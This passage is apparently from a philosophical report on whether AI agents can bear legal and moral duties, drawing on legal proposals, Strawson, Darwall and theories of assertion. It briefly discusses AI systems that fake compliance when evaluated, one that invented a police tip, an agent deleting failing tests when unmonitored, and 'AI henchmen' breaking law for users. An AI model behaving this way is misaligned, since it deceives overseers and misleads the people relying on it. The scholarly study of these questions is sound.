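The ship example also fits an ownerless AI imperfectly. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could seize the agent's operating capital or "arrest" its core software. This could compensate victims and stop a dangerous system, which are good enough reasons to do it. But arresting a ship also puts pressure on an owner who wants it back, and an ownerless AI has no one to pressure in this way. Seizure can deter the agent only if the agent itself takes the prospect of losing its money into account, which a ship cannot do. If the agent can, the case for giving it duties depends on that ability and gains little from the comparison with ships.

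Their other main example suggests that the same ability is necessary. In 2017 New Zealand granted legal personhood to the Whanganui River, which local Māori regard as an ancestor. People have duties of guardianship towards the river. In return, according to Leibo and colleagues, the river counts as having already done its duty by existing. A community can assign rights to almost anything, but it can assign a duty that might be breached only to something that can also comply.

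### Legal duties without legal personhood

In a 2025 *Fordham Law Review* article, O'Keefe and three other legal scholars propose that legislators impose legal duties on AI agents themselves and require agents in high-stakes settings to refuse illegal orders. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents so loyal that they would break the law for their users, especially users in government whom courts struggle to hold to account.

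An agent with such duties would be what they call a legal actor. For an agent to be a legal actor, a legal system must treat some actions as the agent's own and impose duties on it. The system need not give the agent any rights, so a legal actor need not be a legal person. The law already allows the reverse imbalance, since young children have many rights and few duties. The authors acknowledge that the historical precedent for duties without rights is slavery, which they condemn and do not offer as a model. Whether it would be fair to treat AI systems this way is a separate question from whether it is legally possible.

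The authors think it makes sense to impose a duty on anything that can reason about the law and adjust its behaviour accordingly. We blame the stabber and not the knife, they write, but if a knife could sense that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its own blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. This condition distinguishes models that lie from dogs that bite, which Kelsen's account could not do. A language model can read a statute, apply it to the case at hand and decline to go on, whereas a dog cannot find out what the statute prohibits.

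Designing AI agents to follow the law is difficult if no law applies to them. Cullen O'Keefe calls this the law-grounding problem in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (2025). Existing laws impose duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons. Making them legal actors would solve the problem by giving them actual duties. The alternative, which O'Keefe calls the fictive approach, is to simulate those duties by treating an AI agent as breaking a law if a human who did the same thing would have broken it. O'Keefe acknowledges that this approach has advantages. It requires no new legal category, and lawyers already reason similarly about a king who is immune from prosecution when they ask whether his conduct would be unlawful if he were not immune.

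O'Keefe nonetheless prefers actual duties in some cases, for these reasons:

- **Strange conduct.** An agent might deal with hundreds of people at once, delegate work to copies of itself and erase its own memory. A jury could hardly decide whether a human being who did all that would have been negligent.
- **Laws for AI only.** Legislators may want to prohibit things that only an AI agent can do. No human being could break such a law, so the comparison gives no answer.
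- **Employers' liability.** Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work, but only if the employee did commit a legal wrong. Applying this rule to the people who use AI agents requires either that the agent had a duty or a second fiction.
- **Keeping options open.** Once a legal system recognises an agent as a bearer of duties, it can more easily give the agent rights later, though it need not.

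The point about laws for AI only is the most persuasive, but legislators can address those laws to companies instead. For instance, they could prohibit a company from running agents that copy themselves without permission. All four reasons also concern making the work of courts and legislators easier. They are good reasons for creating a duty, and they would apply even if nothing beyond the legal system required the agent to comply.

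### What current law does

So far, courts and legislators have mostly not placed duties on AI systems themselves. Blycha, Myint and colleagues note in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. On 16 November 2026, the State of California sued OpenAI, rather than its AI agents, over alleged cyberattacks involving those agents.

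Some bills have used the fictive approach without calling it that. O'Keefe and colleagues list several, including a 2024 California bill in which the definition of one kind of critical harm depended on whether a model's conduct would be a crime if a human committed it. The governor vetoed it. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would make certain developers strictly liable for injuries if the model's conduct would count as negligence or an intentional wrong in "an adult human of sound mind". A draft European code of practice listed "lawlessness" among the dangerous tendencies of AI models, and defined it by the duties that similarly situated persons would have. All three compare the model with a person and place the burden on its developer.

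Lawmakers disagree about whether AI should have legal personhood. The European Parliament suggested "electronic personhood" for robots in 2017, according to thenote.app's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents*. Legislators in a handful of American states have since introduced bills that would explicitly bar AI from legal personhood, while President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed in 2026 to let AI agents own and manage things and bear responsibility. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, Ehrett (2026) criticizes the idea of AI personhood but sees signs that the United States will eventually recognize some form of it, because American law develops by analogy and could build on existing legal statuses.

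These disagreements are what one would expect if lawmakers confer legal status on AI systems. An AI agent might then have legal duties in Buenos Aires and none in Salt Lake City without either legislature being mistaken about what the agent is. The disagreements are harder to explain if AI systems have some legal status by nature, which lawmakers only recognize.

### Compliance for show

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that duties without personhood are legally coherent and gives existing examples. Spanish law recognises *entidades sin personalidad jurídica*, entities without legal personality, such as investment funds and communities of flat owners in a building. They have tax numbers and separate assets, and claimants and regulators can sue or fine them in their own name. British authorised unit trusts are similar. A regulator could treat an AI agent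 as a fund of this kind, approve it before deployment, and take fines from a dedicated pool of money.

Hernandez Delgado doubts that AI agents would reliably obey the law. Experiments have shown that capable models can recognise when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour to pass. An agent might therefore obey the law in tests and break it once oversight weakens, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". This is a serious objection to relying on legal duties for safety, and O'Keefe and colleagues agree that AI agents will not follow the law by default. But it does not show that the agents would have no duties. A man who drives carefully only when he sees a police car has the same duty as other drivers, and he breaches it the rest of the time.

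Hernandez Delgado also asks whether agents should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows the letter may defeat the law's purpose by taking the nearest course of action the wording permits. To follow the spirit, it has to work out what the law is for, which takes moral and social judgment. But training agents on law was attractive partly because it would avoid arguments about whose moral judgment to train into them.

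*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a report on a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, gives a partial answer. Legal systems, unlike morality, have procedures for settling disputes about what a rule means, so an agent could try to predict what a court would decide. The agent then needs to exercise less moral judgment of its own. Prediction helps less in cases that no court has considered, and new kinds of agent will produce many of these.

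Some Cambridge participants also worried that calling an AI a legal actor would draw attention away from its developer. O'Keefe and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that developers are creating and directing a new type of actor, and that saying so makes their responsibilities clearer. Other participants thought a court could not fairly decide whether an agent had breached a duty unless the agent had some rights, such as a right to a lawyer or an appeal. The workshop report concedes this, so a legal actor would in practice need at least a few rights.

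### Somebody to sue

The economist Shruti Rajagopalan argues that giving an AI legal status would achieve little. According to the abstract of her 2026 paper in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, legal systems have recognised non-human persons for two thousand years, including Roman corporate bodies, Hindu idols and rivers. Each had human officeholders whom the authorities could find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents reverse this arrangement, since they can act without legal status and sometimes without an identifiable human in charge.

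Rajagopalan distinguishes agents that one firm builds and deploys, agents whose developer and deployer are separate but known, and agents for which neither can be identified. She tests five legal routes to compensation, including negligence and strict liability, and finds that all of them fail for the third group because there is nobody to bear responsibility. Personhood alone would not help, since it would give the court a defendant to name but no representative, no assets and no way to make the agent stop. To make a human ultimately responsible again, she proposes borrowing from the rules for aircraft, ships and driverless cars. Agents would need registration, identification, verification, proof that someone can pay compensation, records covering their whole life, and a means of suspending them.

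The examples in Hernandez Delgado support Rajagopalan, since managers or trustees run the funds in question. But Leibo and colleagues also combine personhood with registered identities, money that an agent forfeits for violations, and a registration that courts can revoke. These measures overlap with much of what she proposes. Leibo and colleagues reject the assumption that there will always be a human sponsor, because sponsors die and some deliberately hide. Rajagopalan could reply that the authorities should suspend an agent that has no sponsor. This seems right for most abandoned software, but Leibo and colleagues also describe an AI whose owner dies after businesses have come to trust it to settle their disputes. If its users want it to continue, they could deal with it as a party in its own right, but appointing a new human guardian would usually be simpler.

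The argument therefore leaves a small group of agents for which legal duties are the only practical means of enforcement, and Mill's test, read as asking whether a rule is worth enforcing against AI systems themselves, would rarely count them as bound. Duties for agents could still be useful when there is a human to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to have a duty to build agents that follow the law, and someone has to specify what following the law means for an agent. But the agent's duty would then serve mainly as a standard for judging whether the developer has met its own duty.

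### Inside and outside the institution

A legislature that followed this advice could place AI agents under a legal duty not to file false police reports. That duty would be as real as a company's duty to file accounts, but it would depend entirely on the institution. If the legislature repealed the statute, an agent that then invented a sighting would breach no legal duty, but the victim's family would have the same complaint as before.

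The lawyers mostly accept this limit. O'Keefe and colleagues say they aim to protect life, liberty and the rule of law, not necessarily to track metaphysical truth. Gervais and Nay (2026) similarly argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can attribute agency to AI systems, and get the practical benefits of personhood, without granting them moral standing.

The history of slavery shows that a legal duty is not morally binding just because the proper authorities imposed it. Slave codes imposed duties on enslaved people. Those people had no moral obligation to obey, even though courts enforced the duties and officials took what Hart called the internal point of view towards them.

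Philosophers have suggested that ordinary citizens may be morally obliged to obey the law because they have consented to it, receive a fair share of its benefits, or have a say in making it. An AI agent with duties and almost no rights would have little or none of this. Many laws do prohibit things that people morally ought not to do anyway, such as sending detectives after an innocent passer-by, but this could bind the agent morally only if the moral requirement already applied to it before the statute existed.

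Leibo and colleagues would ask, following the philosopher William James, whether the difference between a legal and a moral duty makes any practical difference. It does when the law doesn't cover a case, is unjust or can't be enforced. Suppose a government orders an agent to compile a list of dissidents for arrest, and the law requires it to obey. If the agent has only conferred duties, it ought to compile the list unless some wider community disapproves strongly enough. If it also has moral duties, it may be obliged to refuse even when everyone around it approves. How the agent should be trained therefore depends on which view is correct.

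A conferred rule can still contribute to a moral duty by making it more specific. Drivers ought to avoid killing one another even before their country decides which side of the road to use. Once it chooses the left, that duty requires them to keep left. Similarly, a statute could specify how an AI agent must label invented text or whom it must alert after a mistake. An agent that already owed people some care would then be morally bound to comply.

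## The view that resentment presupposes an obligation

A legislature can make an AI agent's moral duty more specific only if the agent already has one. Many philosophers of responsibility would look for that duty by asking what people assume when they resent somebody. On their view, a person who resents an injury already assumes that whoever inflicted it was obligated not to. If so, resenting an AI system cannot put it under an obligation, though it commits the resentful person to a view about what kind of thing the system is.

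### Strawson's two attitudes

Philosophers had long argued over whether anyone deserves blame if earlier causes determine everything people do. In his 1962 lecture on free will, "Freedom and Resentment", P. F. Strawson proposed to start instead from how people respond to one another. They care a great deal about the attitudes and intentions that others show towards them, and they resent an injury when it shows ill will or indifference. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, gives the example of Liana, an airline passenger. She has no reason to resent her neighbour if turbulence tips his coffee over her, but she does if he catches her eye, smirks and pours it over her, even though the physical result is the same.

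Someone who resents another person takes what Strawson called a participant attitude. She treats him as a party to a relationship who can be expected to show her some consideration. Someone who takes the objective attitude treats the other person as somebody to manage, cure or train, as a nurse might treat a delirious patient who hits her. Anthropic's practical response to the false tip fits the objective attitude well, since the company could have responded the same way to a system that nobody thought answerable for anything.

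People withdraw resentment because of either an excuse, which concerns the act, or an exemption, which concerns the agent. Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver is the sort of person others could blame, and they expect him to feel terrible, but he is excused because what he did showed no lack of care. A toddler who bites is exempt because a toddler is not yet someone to resent, whatever the circumstances.

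Anthropic seemed to be offering an excuse when it suggested that Claude had probably just been producing sample content and hadn't meant to mislead anyone. But an agent needs an excuse only if it could be blamed without one. If Claude is exempt from blame, as a smoke alarm is, then whether it meant to mislead the police doesn't affect whether it deserves blame, though it still matters to engineers who want to prevent a repetition.

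### Practice or fittingness

Readers of Strawson disagree about how resentment is related to responsibility. On one reading, to be responsible is just to have a place in the practice of resentment, and no further fact makes the resentment correct or mistaken. Tollon reads Strawson in roughly this way, as holding that philosophers had things backwards when they looked for conditions outside the practice that would justify it. On this reading, AI systems would become responsible once enough people sincerely and steadily resented them. This has the same drawback as treating norms as patterns of approval, since if a village resented a woman for killing its cattle by witchcraft, she would be responsible for their deaths.

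A defender can answer that the practice includes ways to correct mistakes. The villagers accept excuses and exemptions, and they would stop resenting the woman if they learned that a disease had killed the cattle. But then a fact about her and the cattle made their resentment mistaken even before they learned about the disease.

That answer leads to the other reading, on which a person is responsible if resentment towards them would be fitting. Resentment is fitting only if they have certain abilities and have fallen short in a certain way. This explains how people can be angry when their anger has no fitting target. In another of Tollon's examples, a self-driving car injures someone and bystanders turn on the driver, but find that there isn't one. Their anger may well persist after they realise that nobody is a fitting target. On this reading, a poll showing that most people resent AI systems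 would be evidence about people's attitudes rather than about whether the systems are responsible.

R. Jay Wallace combined parts of both readings in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994). *Feeling Good*, a review in First Things, quotes his claim that we must understand "the stance of holding someone responsible" before we can say what a responsible agent is. So Wallace starts from the person who judges. He then asks when it would be fair to take that stance towards someone, and the answer depends on what the one being judged is like.

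Wallace also connected the stance to obligation, holding that to hold someone to an obligation is to be disposed to resent them if they breach it, or at least to think that resentment would be appropriate. *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will* (Darwall 2006) quotes an earlier sentence in which Strawson made a similar connection: "The making of the demand is the proneness to such attitudes". A detective might expect true reports from Claude the way she expects correct readings from a thermometer. If the thermometer is wrong, she is annoyed and stops relying on it. Or she might expect honesty *of* Claude, so that a false report would strike her as a kind of mistreatment. She holds Claude to an obligation only in the second case.

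Holding someone to an obligation does not show that they have it, since I can hold my neighbour to a promise she never made. Wallace's connection between resentment and obligation describes what people are doing when they treat Claude as obliged. To find out whether they are right, we need to know what characteristics the target of such a demand must have.

### Blame as address

Gary Watson argued in "Responsibility and the Limits of Evil" (1987) that blame is a form of moral address. Resentment expresses a demand for regard, and it makes sense to address a demand only to someone who can understand it. We exempt toddlers from blame because they cannot yet understand what we are demanding of them. Their upbringing caused their behaviour, but that is not enough to exempt them, since it is true of adults as well.

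The demand does not have to reach its target. People resent the dead, and they curse drivers who are out of earshot. So resentment of the instance that wrote to the Philadelphia police could still be fitting even though that instance had stopped running by the time anyone found out. That depends on whether the instance could have understood the demand when it filled in the form.

Language models surely can understand a demand in one sense, since they readily explain what "do not invent evidence" means and why police forces care about it. But Watson's condition is that the target of resentment can understand a demand *as* a demand, which is more than predicting that somebody will be displeased. A clever enough dog might learn what makes every owner shout without meeting that condition.

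### What others may demand

The philosopher Stephen Darwall has given the most detailed account of what this involves. In his best-known example, which appears in Darwall (2007), *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, someone is standing on your foot. You might get him to see that you are in pain, hoping he will want it to stop. That would give him a reason to move his foot, but anyone else who could move it would have the same reason, and a whimper might convey it as well as words. Or you might demand that he get off your foot. This gives him a reason that depends on your authority to make the demand. If he accepts that reason, he also has to accept that you may complain if he doesn't move.

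Darwall calls reasons of this kind second-personal because they hold between one person and another. He argues that moral obligations are what members of the moral community have the authority to demand of each other. Individual victims also have their own authority to insist on compensation or to forgive. If the false tip breached an obligation, any of us could object to it, but only someone it had harmed, such as a passer-by arrested because of it, could forgive it.

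This makes obligation different from other ways of getting things right or wrong. A person whose conclusion contradicts her premises breaches a requirement of reason, but normally nobody has standing to demand that she be logical. Similarly, a language model that makes a mistake in a proof has not wronged anyone. An obligation is also more than a very strong reason. Darwall imagines a man who avoids stepping on other people's feet and treats this as the weightiest of all considerations, yet denies that he answers to anybody for it. He could not consistently think that he was morally obliged to keep off their feet.

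Many developers would be happy with an AI system like that man. It would never file a false report, even if one would help with its task, and it would give the rule priority over everything else. On Darwall's account, its perfect record would not show that it was under an obligation. The system might even be unable to recognise other people's authority, which the man could do but refuses to.

Darwall explains why this ability matters by comparing demands with advice. A doctor's advice to take some pills can be right even if the patient will never understand why she should, because the reason depends only on what would do her good. But if the doctor *blames* her for endangering other people on the ward, he has to suppose that she can see for herself why she shouldn't, at least once he has pointed it out. Darwall calls this ability second-personal competence. An agent has it if it can recognise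 another's legitimate demand and act on it for that reason.

### Pufendorf's Point

Darwall finds the argument for this condition in Samuel Pufendorf, who believed that moral duties came from God's commands and needed to explain how God differed from a very powerful bully. Lerm (2015), in *Moral reasons of our own*, sets out the passages that Darwall quotes from him. In Darwall's quotations, coercion holds up "some object of terror" and "shakes the will with an external force". Someone under an obligation, by contrast, has to acknowledge that the evil for disobeying "falls upon him justly". Darwall calls this distinction Pufendorf's Point. The argument he builds on it runs roughly as follows:

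1. A threat gives its target a motive to comply, which is to avoid the threatened harm.
2. This motive lasts only as long as the target expects the harm, and a robber can create it as easily as a judge.
3. An obligation gives an agent a reason to comply even when the agent could escape the harm.
4. Anyone who holds an agent to an obligation must therefore be offering it some other reason, namely that the demand is legitimate.
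5. An agent can act on that reason only if it can accept the demand as legitimate, make the same demand of itself, and blame itself if it fails.
6. So anyone who holds an agent to an obligation presupposes that it has this ability. If it does not, they can put pressure on it or control it, but they cannot hold it responsible.

In Darwall's example, a sergeant orders a private to do ten push-ups and, when he looks likely to disobey, reminds him that she can put him in detention. If she has the authority to do so, she is telling him how she will hold him responsible. She would be coercing him if she threatened the same detention without that authority. The difference is that a sergeant with authority also offers him a reason to obey that he could accept even if he knew he could get away with disobeying.

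Lerm also argues from the Last Judgment that holding someone to account must be something other than correcting their behaviour. In the traditional story, God holds people to account after their lives are over, when no punishment can improve their conduct. Retraining a model, by contrast, aims only at future conduct. Schaab, in *Kant and the Second Person*, uses Darwall's word "goading" for attempts to move an agent purely by consequences that the agent already wants or wants to avoid. Goading includes bribes as well as threats, so it makes no difference here whether a developer trains a model with a reward of plus 10 or minus 10.

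The condition about self-blame requires only that an agent be able to blame itself. If the agent had to actually do so, Hart's hardened swindler would have no obligation to pay his rent. He meets the condition if he could see that the landlord is entitled to the money. Pufendorf's Point exempts only those who cannot hold themselves to a demand.

Anyone who holds Claude to an obligation presupposes that it is competent, but presupposing this does not make it true. If it is false, everyone who resents Claude is mistaken, even if a million people do. The argument therefore gives a condition that an AI system has to meet, but it is easily misread as showing that resentment can make the system meet it.

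Darwall also draws a much stronger conclusion, that whoever addresses a demand must grant the addressee equal authority to make demands. Stern (2014), in *Divine Commands and Secular Demands*, thinks this does not follow. A whole platoon can blame a soldier for ignoring the sergeant, and he can blame himself, without any of them gaining the power to give the sergeant orders. This dispute bears on what people might owe the AI systems they blame. But Stern accepts the modest part of Darwall's argument, that to regard an authority as legitimate is to see oneself as blameworthy for defying it.

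### Does the account go in a circle?

Darwall ties wrongness to blame, and Mill ties it to deserved punishment. Both face the same charge of circularity, since an agent seems to deserve blame or punishment only for acts that are already wrong. Stern recounts that Leibniz made a similar complaint about Pufendorf in 1706. Pufendorf derived every duty from a superior's command but also required the superior to have just cause. Leibniz asked where a superior could get that just cause if no superior had yet commanded anything.

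Darwall replies that he is not trying to reduce wrongness to something else. In Darwall (2017), *What Are Moral Reasons?*, he holds that an act is wrong if and only if it is of a kind that would be blameworthy without an adequate excuse. He says this does not reduce wrongness to blameworthiness, because a person with a good excuse can do wrong without deserving blame. In his view, obligation, authority, legitimate demand and accountability form a family of concepts that imply one another, and facts that leave all of them out cannot establish any of them.

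A circle of this kind can still be informative. We can't explain what a debt is or what a creditor is without mentioning the other, yet if you find out that there is no creditor, you know that there is no debt. Darwall's circle also explains a common sort of disagreement. Two people may agree that the morally best thing you could do is to make a huge personal sacrifice for strangers, but disagree about whether it would be *wrong* not to. They already agree about which act has the strongest moral reasons behind it, so Darwall concludes that they disagree about whether others could rightly blame you for declining.

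The circle cannot be used to work out which acts are wrong. Darwall relies on principles that free and rational people could not reasonably reject to settle that, according to a review of his main book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The natural explanation of why it is wrong to invent a sighting would then be that nobody could reasonably accept a principle that let informants make up evidence about them. This explanation doesn't refer to anyone's resentment.

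*Moral Obligation* (Schaab 2022) discusses a related objection from Wallace's later work and from Ariel Zylberman. People are obligated not to enslave others whether or not anybody demands that they refrain. The obligation seems to warrant the demand, so the demand can't be what creates the obligation. Schaab answers on Darwall's behalf that an obligation depends on what people could *legitimately* demand, whether or not they do. He argues that the standards of legitimacy belong to the practice of making demands and are not moral rules that existed before it.

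This seems the right answer, but it creates a problem for Darwall. *Rights and the second-person standpoint* finds a dilemma in his claims that a demand gives its addressee a reason that would not otherwise exist, and that all moral obligation is second-personal in just this way. The first claim fits the sergeant, whose private had no duty to do push-ups until she told him to, but not slavery, which was wrong before anyone objected. Once Darwall's defenders say that a demand only has to be available, actual demands no longer help create the most basic obligations.

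Stern, Darwall and Lerm disagree about where obligations come from, but none of them thinks that actual resentment creates them either. Stern points out that blame is a response to reasons the agent already had and does not supply new ones, and he quotes Darwall as saying much the same. Lerm doubts that Darwall has shown that second-personal reasons exist, and thinks that moral reasons that exist independently of anyone's demands explain accountability better.

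### Psychopaths

Psychopaths are the hardest human case for this view. They can be intelligent and articulate, and can often say which acts other people consider wrong, yet they seem to feel little guilt or concern for the people they hurt. Following the philosopher David Shoemaker, Tollon distinguishes three kinds of responsibility to explain our mixed reactions to psychopaths, then applies the same distinctions to AI systems.

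| Kind of responsibility | What people respond to | Typical responses | Psychopaths | AI systems, according to Tollon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Character | Admiration, disdain | Responsible | Exempt, because they care about nothing |
| Answerability | Judgment | Pride, regret | Responsible | Exempt, because they cannot justify what they do |
| Accountability | Regard for others | Resentment, indignation | Exempt | Exempt, because they cannot weigh others' interests |

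We can despise a psychopath's character and ask him why he did what he did. But on Tollon's account, resentment is inappropriate if the psychopath cannot take up his victim's point of view and see that he has done wrong.

Darwall thinks people can be morally obliged to do something only if they are answerable to someone for it. If a psychopath who kills someone really is exempt from accountability, it seems to follow, uncomfortably, that he had no moral obligation not to kill.

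One could accept this but insist that the killing was still terrible and that others were entitled to prevent it by force. Or one could doubt that psychopaths are as incompetent as the argument requires. A psychopath who protests that his business partner had no right to cheat him evidently knows what a legitimate demand is, at least when he makes it himself. Many real psychopaths may be like this, but the problem remains for any who cannot recognise anyone's authority.

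One could instead reject step 5 as a condition on obligation and say that a duty binds anyone who can understand what it requires and is able to comply. On this view the psychopath did wrong even if there is no point in addressing demands to him. AI systems could then have obligations much more easily, since a capable language model can usually describe what a rule requires and act accordingly. But "wrong" would lose its connection with what others may hold the agent to, which is what distinguished an obligation from a good reason. An inability to accept demands must also exempt both the psychopath and an AI system or neither, so anyone who holds the psychopath to his duty despite that inability needs a different reason to exempt the AI system.

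The comparison also shows that fluent moral talk proves little, since a psychopath can deliver a perfect apology without meaning it. But AI systems may give people less to resent than psychopaths do. A psychopath who pours coffee over Liana for fun shows contempt for her, so she has something to resent even if her complaint would be lost on him. If Anthropic's explanation of the tip is right, Claude showed no contempt for the detectives, and perhaps no attitude to them at all. On the other hand, a language model may refuse a harmful request and give the interests of the person at risk as its reason, which a psychopath might never do sincerely. Experiments are needed to determine whether those interests actually cause the refusal.

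### Are AI systems fitting targets?

Tollon argues that AI systems are not fitting targets of blame on any of the three counts. Shouting at a phone that crashes may be cathartic, but the anger behind resentment aims at revenge, and it is absurd to take revenge on a phone. More sophisticated systems are no better as targets, because any values they seem to stand for come from the people who designed and deployed them. They can explain their outputs in technical terms but cannot justify them, and because they have no point of view of their own, they cannot take up anyone else's. The philosopher Dina Babushkina has likewise argued against treating AI systems as fitting targets of blame.

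Some parts of Tollon's argument have held up better than others. His examples in 2022 were recommendation systems, diagnostic tools and a therapeutic robot seal, none of which could defend its actions. Today's language models regularly offer justifications in ordinary moral language and revise them when someone objects. Tollon could reply that these only resemble justifications, but he would then need to explain what is missing. His claim that a system's values really belong to its designers is close to Owen's argument about criminals' upbringing, and needs more support than he gives it. Tollon's best point is that a system that cannot give any weight to another party's interests cannot show that party too little regard, so there is nothing to resent.

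Consciousness may be what is missing. Tollon thinks it is enough for his purposes that no AI system is conscious yet. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, similarly holds that praise and censure make sense only when directed at conscious beings. Jen Semler disagrees. In a paper that the MINT Lab summarises, she argues that a moral agent needs to be able to act, to have moral concepts, to respond to moral reasons and to have moral understanding, and that an entity could meet these conditions without being conscious.

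In *Robots and reactive attitudes*, Gregory Antill (2024) comes closer to Strawson's own terms. He argues that sufficiently sophisticated AI systems might be appropriate objects of reactive attitudes even if they are not conscious. But his example is love, and he concludes that such systems might be appropriate objects of moral concern. That would make them moral patients, entities whose interests matter morally for their own sake, but it would not yet give them duties. It is fitting for parents to love a newborn baby, though the baby owes them nothing. To get from Antill's conclusion to obligations, one would have to show that resentment can be fitting too, and resentment requires much more of its target than love does.

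The disagreement about consciousness largely depends on what self-blame is. Darwall describes guilt as a feeling, the sense that others rightly hold one responsible, and adds that people naturally express it by admitting fault, apologising and making amends. If the feeling is essential to self-blame, then an AI system that feels nothing cannot hold itself to a demand, and Pufendorf's Point rules it out as a bearer of obligations. But the six steps require an agent that can accept a demand as legitimate, comply for that reason, and judge itself at fault if it doesn't, and none of them mentions feeling. Anyone who also requires felt guilt needs an argument for it. The most promising would be that an agent to which nothing matters cannot take a demand seriously, however well it reasons about one.

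Without that requirement, one could look for second-personal competence in an AI system. An AI agent that merely tries to avoid losses will treat its operator's penalty for deleting a failing test just like an intruder's threat to penalise it unless it leaks private records. A competent agent would treat the operator's demand as a reason to leave the test in place even with the monitoring switched off, but would see no reason to obey the intruder beyond the harm that refusing might bring. It should also be able to reject demands the operator has no right to make, because an agent that can't do so might only have learned whose orders to follow.

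General intelligence would not guarantee this. Darwall describes a "naïve practical reasoner", an agent that acts to bring about the outcomes it judges best but never regards anyone as having authority over what it does. His argument against Kantians who try to derive morality from rational agency alone requires that such a reasoner be possible. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks why this reasoner should count as making a mistake rather than as being a different sort of agent, and compares it to an oak, which is not defective because it cannot move about.

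An AI system might be this sort of agent. It could outperform people at nearly everything, and even protect their interests because it gave a high ranking to outcomes in which they flourished, without being answerable to them. People could still steer it by changing what it valued or what it stood to lose. But if it could only ever see their demands as facts to take into account, people would misrepresent it by resenting it, and they would have to deal with it in some other way.

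## Whether AI speakers are bound by the norms of conversation

Many philosophers think that conversation has rules that apply to people simply because they make statements. Similarly, anyone who plays chess has to move the bishop diagonally, whatever they think about morality, because the rule is part of the game. If conversation does have such rules, AI systems could owe something to the people they talk to even if they have no other obligations.

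Most of the debate concerns assertion, which means stating that something is so. Suppose Mina buys boots online and, sixty days later, asks the shop's chatbot whether she can still return them. The chatbot says customers have ninety days, but the real limit is thirty. When Mina finds the rule on another page and points it out, the chatbot apologises and agrees, but a few minutes later it tells her again that she has ninety days. She could fairly complain about a human shop assistant who did this, especially the second time. It is less clear that she has the same complaint against the chatbot.

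### Knowing the rule and being in the game

Philosophers disagree about whether the rule of assertion requires a statement to be true, or requires the speaker to know it, believe it or have good grounds for it. Many also think an utterance is an assertion only if the rule applies to it. Someone who says "the bank is closed" to test a microphone breaks no rule if the bank is open, because she hasn't told anybody anything. So Mina can accuse the chatbot of breaking the rule only if it asserted something.

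In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever sort theories of assertion by whether they define it by its norms, effects, causes or associated commitments. They expect that philosophers who abstract far enough from human speakers will find some notion of assertion that fits machines. That is probably true, but a notion designed to fit machines might no longer carry the obligations that make assertion relevant to this report.

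Language models seem to know the rule for what people may assert. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tested how models reason about what a speaker called Robin may say in twelve situations, and compared the results with several possible rules. The closest match was probably the rule that people may assert only what they believe. But a model that applies this rule to Robin may not be bound by it, just as a spectator who knows the rules of chess isn't bound by them while watching a game.

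### Something to lose

Butlin and Viebahn's *AI assertion* (2025) sets two requirements for a system to be able to assert. The first is that some of its outputs have a descriptive function, which means roughly that their job is to be true or informative. A language model that has completed only the first stage of training doesn't meet this requirement, because its job is only to continue text in a probable way, and a common falsehood may do that as well as a truth. Developers can train it further for "groundedness" or "correctness" by rewarding answers that sources support. Accuracy then helps explain why the model produces the sentences it does, so its sentences may acquire the function of describing the world.

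The second requirement is that those the system interacts with must be able to sanction it. Butlin and Viebahn derive this from the idea that assertion is a social practice governed by norms. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out the three conditions that such sanctions involve:

1. Listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility.
2. The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
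3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Butlin and Viebahn defend the third condition with an imaginary thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its accuracy and it responds to their verdicts, but it seems absurd to say that it asserts the temperature or that pressing the button sanctions it. The thermometer would pass a test like the one Leibo and colleagues use, which requires only that disapproval make a behaviour less likely. Butlin and Viebahn think a sanction must also matter to its target.

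In a paper accepted in April 2024, Butlin and Viebahn considered two chatbots, Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow. Human ratings had shaped such systems, which might therefore meet the second condition. But they concluded that "there is no sense in which this is bad for the systems", because the systems had no interests. To have interests, a system would probably need to be conscious or to care about something in itself or its surroundings.

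On this account, the shop's chatbot never asserted anything, so it broke no rule of assertion either time. Mina can stop trusting it, as she might a faulty thermometer, but she can't sanction it.

One might object that some human speakers have nothing to lose either. A swindler who is leaving town for good won't suffer when his customers find him out, yet he certainly lied to them. Butlin and Viebahn can answer that a speaker need only be *capable* of being sanctioned, as the swindler is, since he has interests that a loss of credibility could damage. Unlike Austin, they do not base a speaker's obligation on the chance, however small, of a penalty on that occasion. On their view, being open to sanctions determines who can take part in the practice, and its norms apply to those who do.

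Williams and Bayne think the thermometer example proves less than it seems to. A thermometer has no interests, but it also can't explain or defend its readings, switch from stating to joking, or understand anything in a robust sense. Any of these gaps might be why we refuse to call it a speaker. If we imagine adding those abilities one at a time, we become less confident in refusing, even though the thermometer still has nothing to lose. This is a good objection, because the thermometer lacks several things at once, so the example can't show which of them matters.

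They themselves propose that chatbots are proto-asserters, whose utterances have some features of assertion, or have them only partly. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. It may be neither quite true nor quite false that she has asserted something. On this view, the shop's chatbot proto-asserted the ninety-day rule.

The comparison supports saying that the chatbot partially asserts things, but not that it has a partial obligation. People can correct a speaker long before they can fairly complain about her. When a toddler points at a rhinoceros and says "dino!", her father corrects her. Even if he has to do so ten times, he doesn't think she owed him the right word. Mina's correction of the chatbot may be of this kind.

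### Agents with memories and reputations

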